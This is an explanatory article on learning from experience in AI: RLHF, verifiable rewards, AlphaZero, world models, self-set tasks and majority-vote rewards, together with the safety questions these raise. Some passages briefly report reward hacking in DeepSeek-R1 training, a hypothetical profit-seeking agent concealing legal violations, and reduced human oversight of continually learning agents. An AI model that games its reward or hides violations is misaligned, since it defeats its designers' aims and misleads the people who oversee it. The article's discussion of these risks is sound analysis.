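# AI systems that learn from their own experience: Silver and Sutton's "era of experience" and its safety

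## What does it mean for an AI to learn without human labels?

The "era of experience" is a proposed next stage of artificial intelligence in which systems learn mainly from the results of their own actions and much less from human writing and judgement. The name comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton. Both are known for their work in reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error, making behaviour more likely when it earns a higher numerical reward. They expect agents to learn over months or years, act directly on the world, receive rewards based on measured consequences and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. They also expect these agents to surpass human ability.

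A label is a person's judgement about a particular example. It may be the right answer to a question, an expert's reply for the model to copy, or a choice of the better of two replies. The first chatbots needed many labels, later language models needed fewer per task, and a program that taught itself chess needed none. People also supply things besides labels, and these are easier to overlook.

### From raw text to human ratings

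A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer, but people did write it. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code, so the model had already been trained on a lot of worked reasoning before any later training.

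A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since both occur on web pages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem in its InstructGPT models, using a method that became standard. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good replies to prompts. The team then trained the model to imitate these replies on about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

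The next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors ranked several of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which reply a contractor would prefer. The language model then answered another 31,000 prompts, which had no labels, and the reward model scored each answer in the contractors' place. OpenAI's raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

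Even RLHF does much of its learning with no person looking at the answer, but it still depends on the contractors' opinions, which the reward model has learned to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their training fits the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers. Silver and Sutton object that raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a strategy they fail to appreciate gets no reward, even if it would have worked well.

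### One sum, eight attempts

The vocabulary of RL is easiest to explain with a small example. Suppose trainers have a model work out 17 × 24 eight times, with a little randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differ. Two attempts end in the correct answer, 408, and six end in wrong answers.

The policy is the rule that picks each next word, which here is the language model itself. The reward function turns what happened into a number. In this example it is a few lines of code that compare the final figure with 408 and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The value function estimates how much reward is still to come. Before the model has written anything, 0.25 is a fair estimate, because two attempts in eight succeed. The estimate should rise after a correct line such as 17 × 20 = 340 and fall after an error such as 17 × 20 = 320, though not quite to zero, because the model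 may go back and correct the mistake.

Training works on the gap between the reward and what one could have expected. Some RL methods train a second large network to supply the expectation. A cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), just uses the average of the group. For attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ it computes an advantage

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

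With two successes in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the words in the two right attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely, within a limit on how much one step can change the policy. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

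Somebody chose this sum and wrote the comparison, and a person or machine supplied the answer, 408, but nobody had to read the eight attempts.

### Rewards from an automatic check

Researchers call this kind of reward verifiable because a program, rather than a person, checks the result. The best-known early demonstration in language models came in January 2025, when *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described a model trained without the imitation stage. DeepSeek applied RL directly to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base and named the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

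The procedure was the same as in the example, on a larger scale. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO compared them with one another. For maths problems, the program checked the final answer against a reference answer; for coding problems, it ran the code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that put the reasoning and the final answer in separate marked sections. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or more than five million attempts. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer, and it began rechecking its own steps, though no example in this stage had shown it how.

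Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to reasoning ability is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, and that large-scale human annotation isn't needed. This fairly describes this stage, but people did a good deal of work to provide the questions and the checker. The team assembled 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming contest questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, along with answers or tests for them. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to check them. The team also says that pretraining had already equipped the model to produce plausible solutions, so RL could pick out and strengthen the good ones.

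R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within one line of reasoning, and it was poor at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore brought back human judgement for the released model, DeepSeek-R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the output. Late in training, DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The preferences behind the helpfulness model came from another DeepSeek model, which compared pairs of answers in place of human raters. Removing the human rater can thus mean replacing a person's opinion with a test, as in the maths problems, or with another model's opinion. Guo and colleagues found that long training on the second kind of reward led to reward hacking, where the model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, so they confined it to the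 last 400 of 1,700 steps.

### AlphaZero, which saw no human games

DeepMind's game-playing programs had gone further years earlier. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, had learned partly from records of human play. Its successor AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), used no human games and started from random weights, given only the rules of the game.

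AlphaZero is one network with two outputs. Given a board position, it produces a probability for each move, **p** (the policy), and a single number *v*, the result it expects (the value). To choose a move, the program searches ahead through many simulated continuations, and the network steers it towards the promising ones. The search ends with its own move probabilities, **π**, which are usually better than the network's first guess because they rest on looking ahead. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game is over, and the rules then give the outcome *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training reduces the quantity

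(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, and the second pulls the network's move choices towards those of the search. The third keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next games against itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate. After four hours of training on about 5,000 specialised chips, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

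Board games suit this method unusually well. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. A computer that has the rules therefore has a perfect simulator. It can play out any line of moves without error, millions of times, with very little computation per game, and always tell who won. Sutton makes the same point in a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, arguing that RL has succeeded in games and mathematics because people already know how a move or a proof step changes the situation. Nobody has such a simulator for a company or a patient. Silver and Sutton accept in their essay that the methods behind AlphaZero never carried over from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones, which is why the field turned to human data.

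### What people still supply

A model can also set its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model write coding problems for itself, while a program that runs code checked the answers. Silver left DeepMind to build a learner with no pretraining at all, and his company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, promises in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* a "superlearner" that imitates nobody and learns endlessly from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". Somebody still has to build that world and set the reward. Explaining the company's method in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, Kahn (2026) notes that in RL the person training the model sets the reward.

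| Case | Starting text | Tasks | Answers | Reward rule | Decision to stop or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, as in InstructGPT | Human writing | Prompts from users and contractors | Contractors' sample replies and rankings | A network that predicts the contractors' preferences | The developer |
| R1-style training with verifiable rewards | Human writing | About 80,000 collected questions, some of them machine-made | Reference answers and test cases | Engineers' code: 1 for a match, 0 otherwise | The developer |
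| Self-play on self-set tasks | Human writing | None; the model writes them | None; running the code gives them | Engineers' code, for setting tasks and for solving them | The developer |
| AlphaZero | None | The game and its rules | None | The rules of the game | The developer |
| A general learner with no pretraining (planned) | None | A training world that people design | None | Whatever the trainers choose to reward | The developer at first; unsettled if learning goes on after release |

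The last row describes an ambition: Sutton has his own design for an agent that learns only from actions, observations and reward, but he told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that nobody can build it yet. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton: AI must evolve on its own like an infant* (Hu, 2026) reports that he thought human-level general AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

In the table's "answers" column, humans appear only in the first two rows. The reward rule depends on people in every row, because they either write it or pick the game that contains it. The last column, human oversight, also has an entry in every row. Oversight here means people's ability to decide what a system trains for, to inspect and test the result, to correct it, and to stop it or refuse to release it. AlphaZero had no human labels, but it was about as thoroughly under human control as a program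 can be. Its makers fixed the length of training in advance and tested the finished program in matches, and it could only make legal moves.

DeepSeek's handling of mixed languages is a modest example of oversight without labels on individual answers. People disliked the mixing they saw in R1-Zero's output, so they added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered the model's scores, but they kept it because readers prefer reasoning they can follow. Oversight can also weaken for reasons unrelated to labels. DeepSeek published R1's weights, and Guo and colleagues warn that others could remove a public model's safety protections through further training.

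Human labelling also provides some oversight, even if no one planned it as a safety measure. Contractors have to read the answers they rank, which gives them thousands of chances to notice something odd. When a program scores five million attempts instead, no one reads them unless someone decides to look. Until then, a mistake in the reward rule pushes the model the same way every time it affects a score.

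The connection is stronger if the system never stops learning. Sutton says in the Sequoia interview that a language model's knowledge currently stays correct because people check it during the later stages of training and then freeze it. He and his co-founder Khurram Javed don't object to pretraining itself, but they want the weights to keep changing after people start to use the model. A safety test before release only covers the weights the model has at that time, so if the weights keep changing, somebody has to keep testing. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods. The disputes over safety are largely about how much oversight people can keep under those conditions without human labels.

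## What do Silver and Sutton propose, and why?

Silver and Sutton wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* as a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. In it they argue, without reporting any experiments, that AI needs a new source of training data. They grant that imitating people has made language models competent at a huge range of tasks, but they doubt that imitation alone can take those models past people in fields such as mathematics and science.

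### Why human data might not be enough

Silver and Sutton first argue that developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing". They give no figures to support either claim.

Silver and Sutton think more text would not help with discovery, because existing text doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved or drugs nobody has tested. They don't mention that these two cases differ. A machine can in principle derive a new theorem from axioms mathematicians have already written down, as long as something catches its errors. But it can't work out from existing text what a new molecule does to the liver if nobody has measured anything similar. The case for acting in the world is therefore stronger for medicine than for mathematics, though the essay's best evidence comes from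 mathematics.

Human raters are the other limit. They approve or reject a plan before anyone has tried it, and Silver and Sutton think this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what a model can learn. That is too strong as a general rule. People often recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced, such as the solution to a riddle, so a model can become somewhat better than its raters before their judgement stops being useful. The ceiling does hold when an idea can only be judged by its results. A doctor comparing two exercise plans for the same patient may be unable to tell which will work.

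Silver and Sutton want data that improves as the learner does. A fixed procedure for making synthetic examples isn't enough, because a model that keeps improving soon learns all it can from it. When an agent acts in an environment, its improving behaviour keeps leading it into new situations. AlphaZero had this advantage because it always played against its current self.

Their main example from outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that was the first program to reach medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with a silver-medal standard on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof writes formal proofs, in a language that lets a program check every step. It started with about 100,000 proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. Its RL algorithm then produced about 100 million more by working with the checking program.

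The ratio is impressive, but the human proofs may have contributed more than their share of the data suggests. AlphaProof may have learned from them how to write a valid proof at all, and without them its early attempts might have failed too often for it to learn from them. Silver and Sutton describe no version trained without human data. As they present it, AlphaProof is a case of a small amount of human data making a large amount of independent learning possible, which is a more modest claim than that human data is unnecessary.

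### One health assistant, four changes

Silver and Sutton expect the new agents to differ from chatbots in how long they learn, how they act, what they are rewarded for and how they reason. One of their examples, an assistant that looks after a user's health, can illustrate all four.

Silver and Sutton describe a chatbot as working in short episodes. A user asks how to sleep better, the model replies, and little or nothing carries over to the next conversation. The health assistant would instead live in a "stream" of experience. It would track the user's sleep, activity and diet for many months through a watch or other wearable devices, and change its advice as trends became clear. It could also give advice that makes things worse at first, such as harder training that might leave the user tired for two weeks but fitter after three months. A system that aims only at a satisfying reply today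 would be unlikely to suggest this.

This learning doesn't have to change the model's weights. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton count any adaptation to feedback as learning, including adaptation "in context", where the model uses earlier results in the text it is currently reading. An assistant that keeps good notes on one user would therefore already be learning from experience in a weak sense.

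The second change is in what the agent can do and observe. Chatbots mostly exchange text with a person. The new agents would also operate apps through the same screens people use, run code and call other software directly. A scientific agent might steer a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory. For the health assistant, the main gain is that it can use the watch's record of how long the user slept instead of relying on the user's own account.

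Those measurements also make a new kind of reward possible, which Silver and Sutton call grounded because it comes from the consequences of an action. The assistant's reward would combine signals such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity level. Its advice would earn reward if those numbers improved, without anyone rating it as good or bad.

Grounded rewards can still come from people. In another of their examples, a user tells a cooking assistant whether a cake was tasty. This differs from a rater's verdict on a recipe because the user has eaten the cake. A person can also report a headache or say how tiring a workout was. The distinction is whether people judge an action beforehand or report its effects afterward. A system could stop using those advance judgments entirely and still depend on people's reports every day.

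Someone also has to decide which measurements stand for health, and how much weight each one gets. Silver and Sutton list many possible signals, including exam results, profit and "likes". An agent that maximised likes would behave very differently from one that maximised exam results. They suggest that a neural network could choose signals to suit each user's goal and correct its choices over time using the user's feedback.

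The last change is in how agents reason. Current reasoning models work through problems in words, largely because developers trained them on human reasoning. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for reasoning. An agent might do better with its own symbols or with long lists of numbers that never become words. For instance, the health assistant might find a pattern in a year of heart-rate data that medicine has no name for, and use it without putting it into words. Its user, or a doctor, would then struggle to understand why it made its recommendations.

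Silver and Sutton worry about efficiency, but also that a model trained on human reasoning will inherit human mistakes. They write that a model trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained it by Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by running experiments and finding that its predictions failed.

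Suppose everyone who ever wrote anything believed that the earth was flat, and developers trained a language model on all their writing. The model would become very good at predicting flat-earth text. If it then wrote its own exercises and a copy of it marked them, it would probably express the same false belief more fluently and consistently. But an agent that could measure noon shadows in two distant towns on the same day would get a result that its beliefs failed to predict, which would give it an error to correct.

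The thought experiment somewhat understates what a model can learn from text. People record many observations in writing, even when their beliefs are false, and a good enough reasoner might work out the earth's shape from sailors' reports of ships sinking below the horizon. But a model that only reads is limited to the measurements people happened to take, while an agent can take a new one to decide between two explanations.

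### Planning with a world model

To connect thinking with consequences, Silver and Sutton propose a world model, a learned component that predicts what will happen after each action the agent might take, including how much reward will follow. The agent can then try out actions on the model before trying them on the world. Starting from the present situation, it imagines *k* steps ahead and scores each possible plan by the predicted total

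*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ + *v*(*s*ₖ).

Each *r* is the reward the model predicts for one step, *s*ₖ is the situation it predicts after step *k*, and *v* is the value function's estimate of the total reward after that. Without the last term, the agent would ignore any reward after step *k*.

Suppose the health assistant is choosing between recommending a local gym and a health podcast, and it earns one point for each beat per minute by which the user's resting heart rate falls over three months. Its world model predicts a 20% chance that the user will go to the gym and a fall of five beats if so, for an expected gain of 1.0. It predicts a 60% chance that the user will listen to the podcast and a fall of one beat if so, for an expected gain of 0.6, so the assistant recommends the gym. After a month the user hasn't been once. The model lowers its estimate for the gym to 8%, the expected gain drops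 to 0.4, and the assistant switches to the podcast. The model corrected its estimate by comparing its prediction with what the user did, without anyone labelling either recommendation.

AlphaZero could search ahead because programmers had given it the rules of the game, which amount to a perfect world model. Silver and his DeepMind colleagues later built MuZero, which learned its own model and planned with it in Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. A model of a person's body and habits would be much harder to learn, and planning would amplify its errors. A planner picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to pick actions whose benefits the model has overestimated. Continued experience should correct those errors, but only after the agent has acted on them.

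The researcher Tom Zahavy also argues for world models. The Decoder reports his point that Einstein came to general relativity by imagining what a freely falling person would feel, and his argument that language models lack the sensory grounding to make a discovery that way. He bases his argument on a few famous episodes in the history of science, so he explains why a world model might help with discovery but doesn't test whether a language model could make discoveries without one.

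World models are an old idea in RL. In 1990, Sutton described Dyna, an algorithm in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. Silver and Sutton argue that language models led the field to neglect such tools because human knowledge did the same job more easily. RLHF could rely on people's judgement where older systems had to estimate value for themselves. Pretraining supplied good first guesses, so models had less need to explore. As a result, they argue, agents lost the ability to find things out for themselves. They want to combine AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the breadth that language models got from human text.

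### The Bitter Lesson and "Reward is enough"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) had already argued against relying on human knowledge. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that exploit computing power end up far ahead of methods built on people's understanding of a problem. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

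Part of the explanation is that computing gets exponentially cheaper, but a typical research project is too short to benefit fully, so adding human knowledge looks like the best available way to improve a system. This helps at first, but the gains later level off, and the added knowledge can even hold back progress. The breakthrough then comes from search or learning on a larger scale. Sutton therefore wanted researchers to build in only the methods that let an agent make discoveries itself.

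Language models only partly fit this history. They succeed through general learning and enormous computing power, as Sutton recommended, but they learn from what people have already worked out. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* treats human text as one more form of built-in human knowledge, helpful at first and limiting later. The historical cases can't prove that the pattern will repeat, because human writing on so many subjects is a far richer starting point than a chess programmer's rules of thumb.

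The second precursor is *Reward is enough* (2021), a paper that Silver and Sutton wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward. A simple goal in a complicated environment may demand many skills, and an agent pursuing it would not need separate training in each one. For example, an agent rewarded only for a bakery's profits would have to predict demand, bargain with suppliers, understand customers, and either follow food safety law or avoid getting caught breaking it.

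The main objection is that a reward sufficient to produce intelligence may not produce an intelligence that does what people want. The bakery agent would use its grasp of food safety law to increase profit, and if concealing a violation were more profitable than fixing it, the agent would use its intelligence to conceal it. Silver and Sutton concede part of this in their essay. They acknowledge that a single reward signal does not, on the face of it, produce a general assistant that users can steer towards whatever they want, which is why they add the adjustable reward. A practical difficulty also remains, because the hypothesis concerns what would happen if an agent maximised a reward very effectively and gives little indication of how much experience the agent would need to get that good.

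Silver and Sutton acknowledge other dangers besides steering. They expect that AI could displace workers, and that autonomous agents with long-term goals could make misuse more dangerous. People will have fewer chances to step in, so such agents must earn a high degree of trust, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They also list three safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when hardware breaks or a pandemic changes society, and can notice when its behaviour upsets people. Its reward function can change too, so signs of human concern might stop a paperclip-making agent before it used up the Earth's resources, though they offer "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Finally, physical experiments such as drug trials take time, which may slow an AI that is improving itself.

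### Two companies and a disagreement about simulation

Silver and Sutton have both since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, based in London, came first. It was incorporated in November 2025, according to UK company records, and Kahn reports that Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. In April it raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed round, or first major investment, in European history. The company was worth $5.1 billion after the investment, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised it. The investors included Nvidia, Google and a British government fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI 'superlearner'* (2026).

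Ineffable's plan is more radical than the essay's. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and the essay doesn't rule out starting from a pretrained language model. Ineffable's "superlearner" would use neither. It would learn in simulated worlds, progressing from basic movement to scientific discoveries. Sequoia Capital supports the idea by citing AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, exceeded 5,000, compared with about 3,700 for the earlier AlphaGo. But the two programs differed in more than their data, so the absence of human games doesn't explain the whole gain. AlphaGo Zero also had a perfect simulator of Go to learn in from the start.

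In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the video-game programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab. Announcing the move, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asked for "fundamentally new ideas", according to Cole (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. His tone had changed noticeably since fifteen months earlier, when he and Silver wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation.

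Oak Lab's central claim is the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in 2024. They argue that the world is so much larger than any agent that no agent can learn all of it in advance, so agents have to rely on approximations and keep updating them. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed apply the same reasoning to simulators, which are also far simpler than the world, and call synthetic data "a big mistake".

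Faster computers give an agent more capacity to learn, but they also let it sense the world in finer detail, so there is more to learn, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes in its account of the big world hypothesis. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which the agent is part of its environment, so the environment is always bigger than the agent, whatever the agent's capacity.

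*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also gives the best argument for the other side. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that capable models converge on the same picture of reality even when they learn from different data. If so, an agent trained in enough simulated worlds might learn the rules of the real one. It could then cope with the real world without further training.

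If the health assistant trained in a simulation, it could try a million exercise plans on simulated bodies before advising a patient, and its early mistakes would hurt nobody. But it would also learn the simulator's errors about how bodies work. Learning from a real user avoids those errors, but each attempt takes weeks, and a bad plan harms the user. Simulation also removes some of the delay that the essay counted as a safety benefit, since a simulated drug trial can finish overnight.

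Silver and Sutton may disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both want agents that keep learning, and an agent could learn how to learn in simulation, then pick up the details of the real world. Silver's simulated worlds also differ from the kind of synthetic data the essay dismissed, because they respond to what the agent does. The disagreement depends mainly on how much of what an agent learns in an artificial world stays true outside it. If most of it does, Ineffable can use computing power to generate the experience its agents need, but if little does, a superlearner might master its training world and still be a beginner in ours.

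The companies' technical plans follow from their answers. Ineffable has chosen Google Cloud and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Oak Lab wants an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Many RL systems store past experience and train on it repeatedly, but Oak Lab's algorithms are supposed to learn from each observation once, as it arrives, without storing it.

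Sutton laid out a design for an agent in *The Oak Architecture*, an invited talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Every part of the agent keeps learning, and every weight has its own step size, which sets how much one new observation can change it. The agent adjusts those step sizes by checking how well it predicts incoming data. It also builds its own concepts in five steps, without being told which concepts are useful. For example, a health assistant might first form a feature, such as "the user has slept well for three nights", and set itself the subtask of bringing that about. It would then learn a way of behaving that does so, learn a model of what follows from that behavior, and use the model to plan.

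A network that never stops learning also has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new things overwrites old skills. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's interview and points to the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his research group. The algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units so that the network can keep learning.

There is little evidence from the companies. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes one result from Oak Lab. The lab's learning method, NetworkIDBD, learned the real pattern in some data, while stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, also learned the noise. This is relevant to an agent that learns from every observation, since many observations are mostly noise, but the experiment tested a learning rule, not a whole agent. Ineffable's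 public announcements up to early December 2026 cover its funding, computers and staff, but no technical results.

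## How can a language model train on tasks it sets itself?

The results published so far come from a more modest starting point than Ineffable's. They begin with a pretrained language model, which writes its own exercises and practises on them. In *Absolute Zero*, from May 2025, Zhao and colleagues had one model set tasks as the proposer and attempt them as the solver. People wrote none of the training tasks or answers. The answers came from a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code.

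### One round of Absolute Zero

At the start of a round, the proposer receives a few tasks from earlier rounds and an instruction to write something different. It then produces a short program and an input. Suppose the program is *f*(*x*) = *x*·*x* + 1 and the input is 3.

Python then runs the program on the input. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, or uses a package that is forbidden because it could damage the computer. It also runs each program twice and rejects any that gives two different outputs, because a program with random results has no single right answer. Here the output is 10 both times, so the system stores the program, input and output as a valid task. Because Python computes the answer, the proposer can set a problem that it couldn't solve itself, and the stored answer will still be right.

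The solver gets part of the task and must supply the rest. In a deduction task, it gets the program and the input 3 and must predict the output, which means following the code step by step. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output 10 and must find an input that produces it. Both 3 and −3 work, so Python runs the program on the solver's answer, and any input that gives 10 counts as correct.

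In an induction task, the solver has to write the program, given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 1 → 2 and 2 → 5. The program 3*x* − 1 fits both pairs. But Python also tests the solver's program on pairs the solver hasn't seen, and for the input 3 this program gives 8 when the right output is 10. To set an induction task, the proposer takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and a description for it. Python then runs the program to get the outputs.

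After the attempts, RL updates the single network on both roles at once. As in GRPO, an attempt counts as good or bad relative to an average. Zhao and colleagues compute a separate average for each of the six combinations of role and task type, so an easy deduction answer isn't compared with a hard induction proposal. The updated model then starts the next round. For the first round, the team supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but they say the model could have started without it.

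### A reward for setting useful problems

The solver's reward is simple:

*r*(solve) = 1 if the answer passes Python's check, and 0 otherwise.

The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. The model attempts each proposed task several times, and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed:

*r*(propose) = 1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right twice has *s* = 0.25 and earns the proposer 0.75. A task with one success earns 0.875, and a task with seven earns only 0.125. If none of the attempts succeed, or all eight do, the proposer gets nothing. (The full system also gives −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one.)

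The task that earns the highest reward is therefore the hardest one that the solver still sometimes gets right. Giving no reward for tasks the solver always or never gets right makes sense, since they would teach it nothing. Rewarding one success more than four is more debatable, because the attempts differ most from one another when half of them succeed, so a task of medium difficulty gives the solver more to learn from.

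A small number of attempts also isn't enough to distinguish a task at the edge of the model's ability from one it passes by luck. Suppose a program's output is always one of eight values and the solver guesses at random. In eight attempts, it will succeed exactly once about 39% of the time, and the proposer will then receive a reward of 0.875 for a task the solver hasn't learned to solve.

### What the model gained, and what people supplied

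Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models to which the Chinese company Alibaba gave extra pretraining on code. Averaged over coding and maths benchmarks, the model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion model gained 10.2 and the 14-billion model gained 13.2. The two larger models both started at about 40 points, so the 14-billion model did benefit more from the same training.

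Surprisingly, the 7-billion model improved more at maths than at coding, though it trained only on code. Its maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, and its coding average from 56.6 to 61.6. Its overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its size trained with RL on human-curated problems. Several models trained on human-written maths problems still had higher maths averages, of up to 45.8. The method helped Meta's Llama-3.1-8B less. That model gained 3.2 points from it, compared with 4.5 points from RL on human-written maths problems.

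"Zero data" describes only the RL stage, which came after pretraining on human text and code. People also built the Python interpreter, chose the three task types, wrote the instructions for both roles, listed the forbidden packages and set the rewards. Two separate questions are whether the training adds new abilities or draws out those learned in pretraining, and how it affects safety. The Llama version sometimes produced worrying reasoning.

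The interpreter is the hardest of these human contributions to replace because it determines the right answer independently of the model. It can't run a geometry question written in English or a request for advice, so researchers who wanted to go beyond code needed another source of reward.

### Letting the attempts vote

One option is to ask the model many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did this for maths questions in ordinary language. They started with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

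*r* = 1 − 2 |*p* − ½|,

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. It earns the full 1 when five answers in ten agree, 0.6 when three or seven do, and nothing when all ten agree. So R-Zero pays most for middling difficulty, where Absolute Zero pays most for near-failure. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver then trains on them as if the majority answer were right.

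After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, had gained about 6.5 points on average across maths benchmarks, but the answers it was learning from had become less accurate. Huang and colleagues took the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct and found that the majority answer was right on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Accuracy fell partly because the reward favours Challenger questions that split the Solver's vote, and the majority answer is less reliable when the vote is split.

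In the fourth round, the model's average maths score fell from 49.1 to 46.5. Smaller models declined sooner, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. Wrong labels can't fully explain the decline. In a separate check using Google's Gemini, the smallest model started to decline when 71% of its labels were still right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% right. The team suspects that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its existing biases.

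When one network played both roles, the labels were less accurate from the first round, at 63% compared with 71% for two networks, and performance fell from the second round onwards. Absolute Zero also uses one network for both roles, but its answers come from running Python, so the solver's mistakes can't affect them.

### When the votes agree on a mistake

Voting can reward a wrong answer, as the earlier multiplication example shows. Suppose the model attempts 17 × 24 eight times. Three attempts reach the correct answer, 408. In the other five, the model fails to carry when it works out 17 × 4, gets 48 instead of 68, and ends at 388. 388 wins the vote and is treated as correct. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each attempt that ends in 388 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each correct attempt gets −1.29. A checker with the correct answer would have given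 the correct attempts +1.29 and the others −0.77, so voting reverses the sign of every advantage.

Collecting more votes helps only if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time. If the other 60% is spread over twelve wrong answers at 5% each, the correct answer, 408, will win almost any large vote. But if the model answers 388 half the time, 388 will usually win instead, and extra attempts will make the wrong label more certain. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question converges to 1 as training goes on, whether or not that answer is correct.

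Models do improve with majority voting despite this proof, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. The proof treats one question at a time, but training adds up the effects of a batch of questions and applies them to the same weights. They measured how much the model's output on a question changed, and found that less than 1% of the change came from that question and the rest came from the others in the batch.

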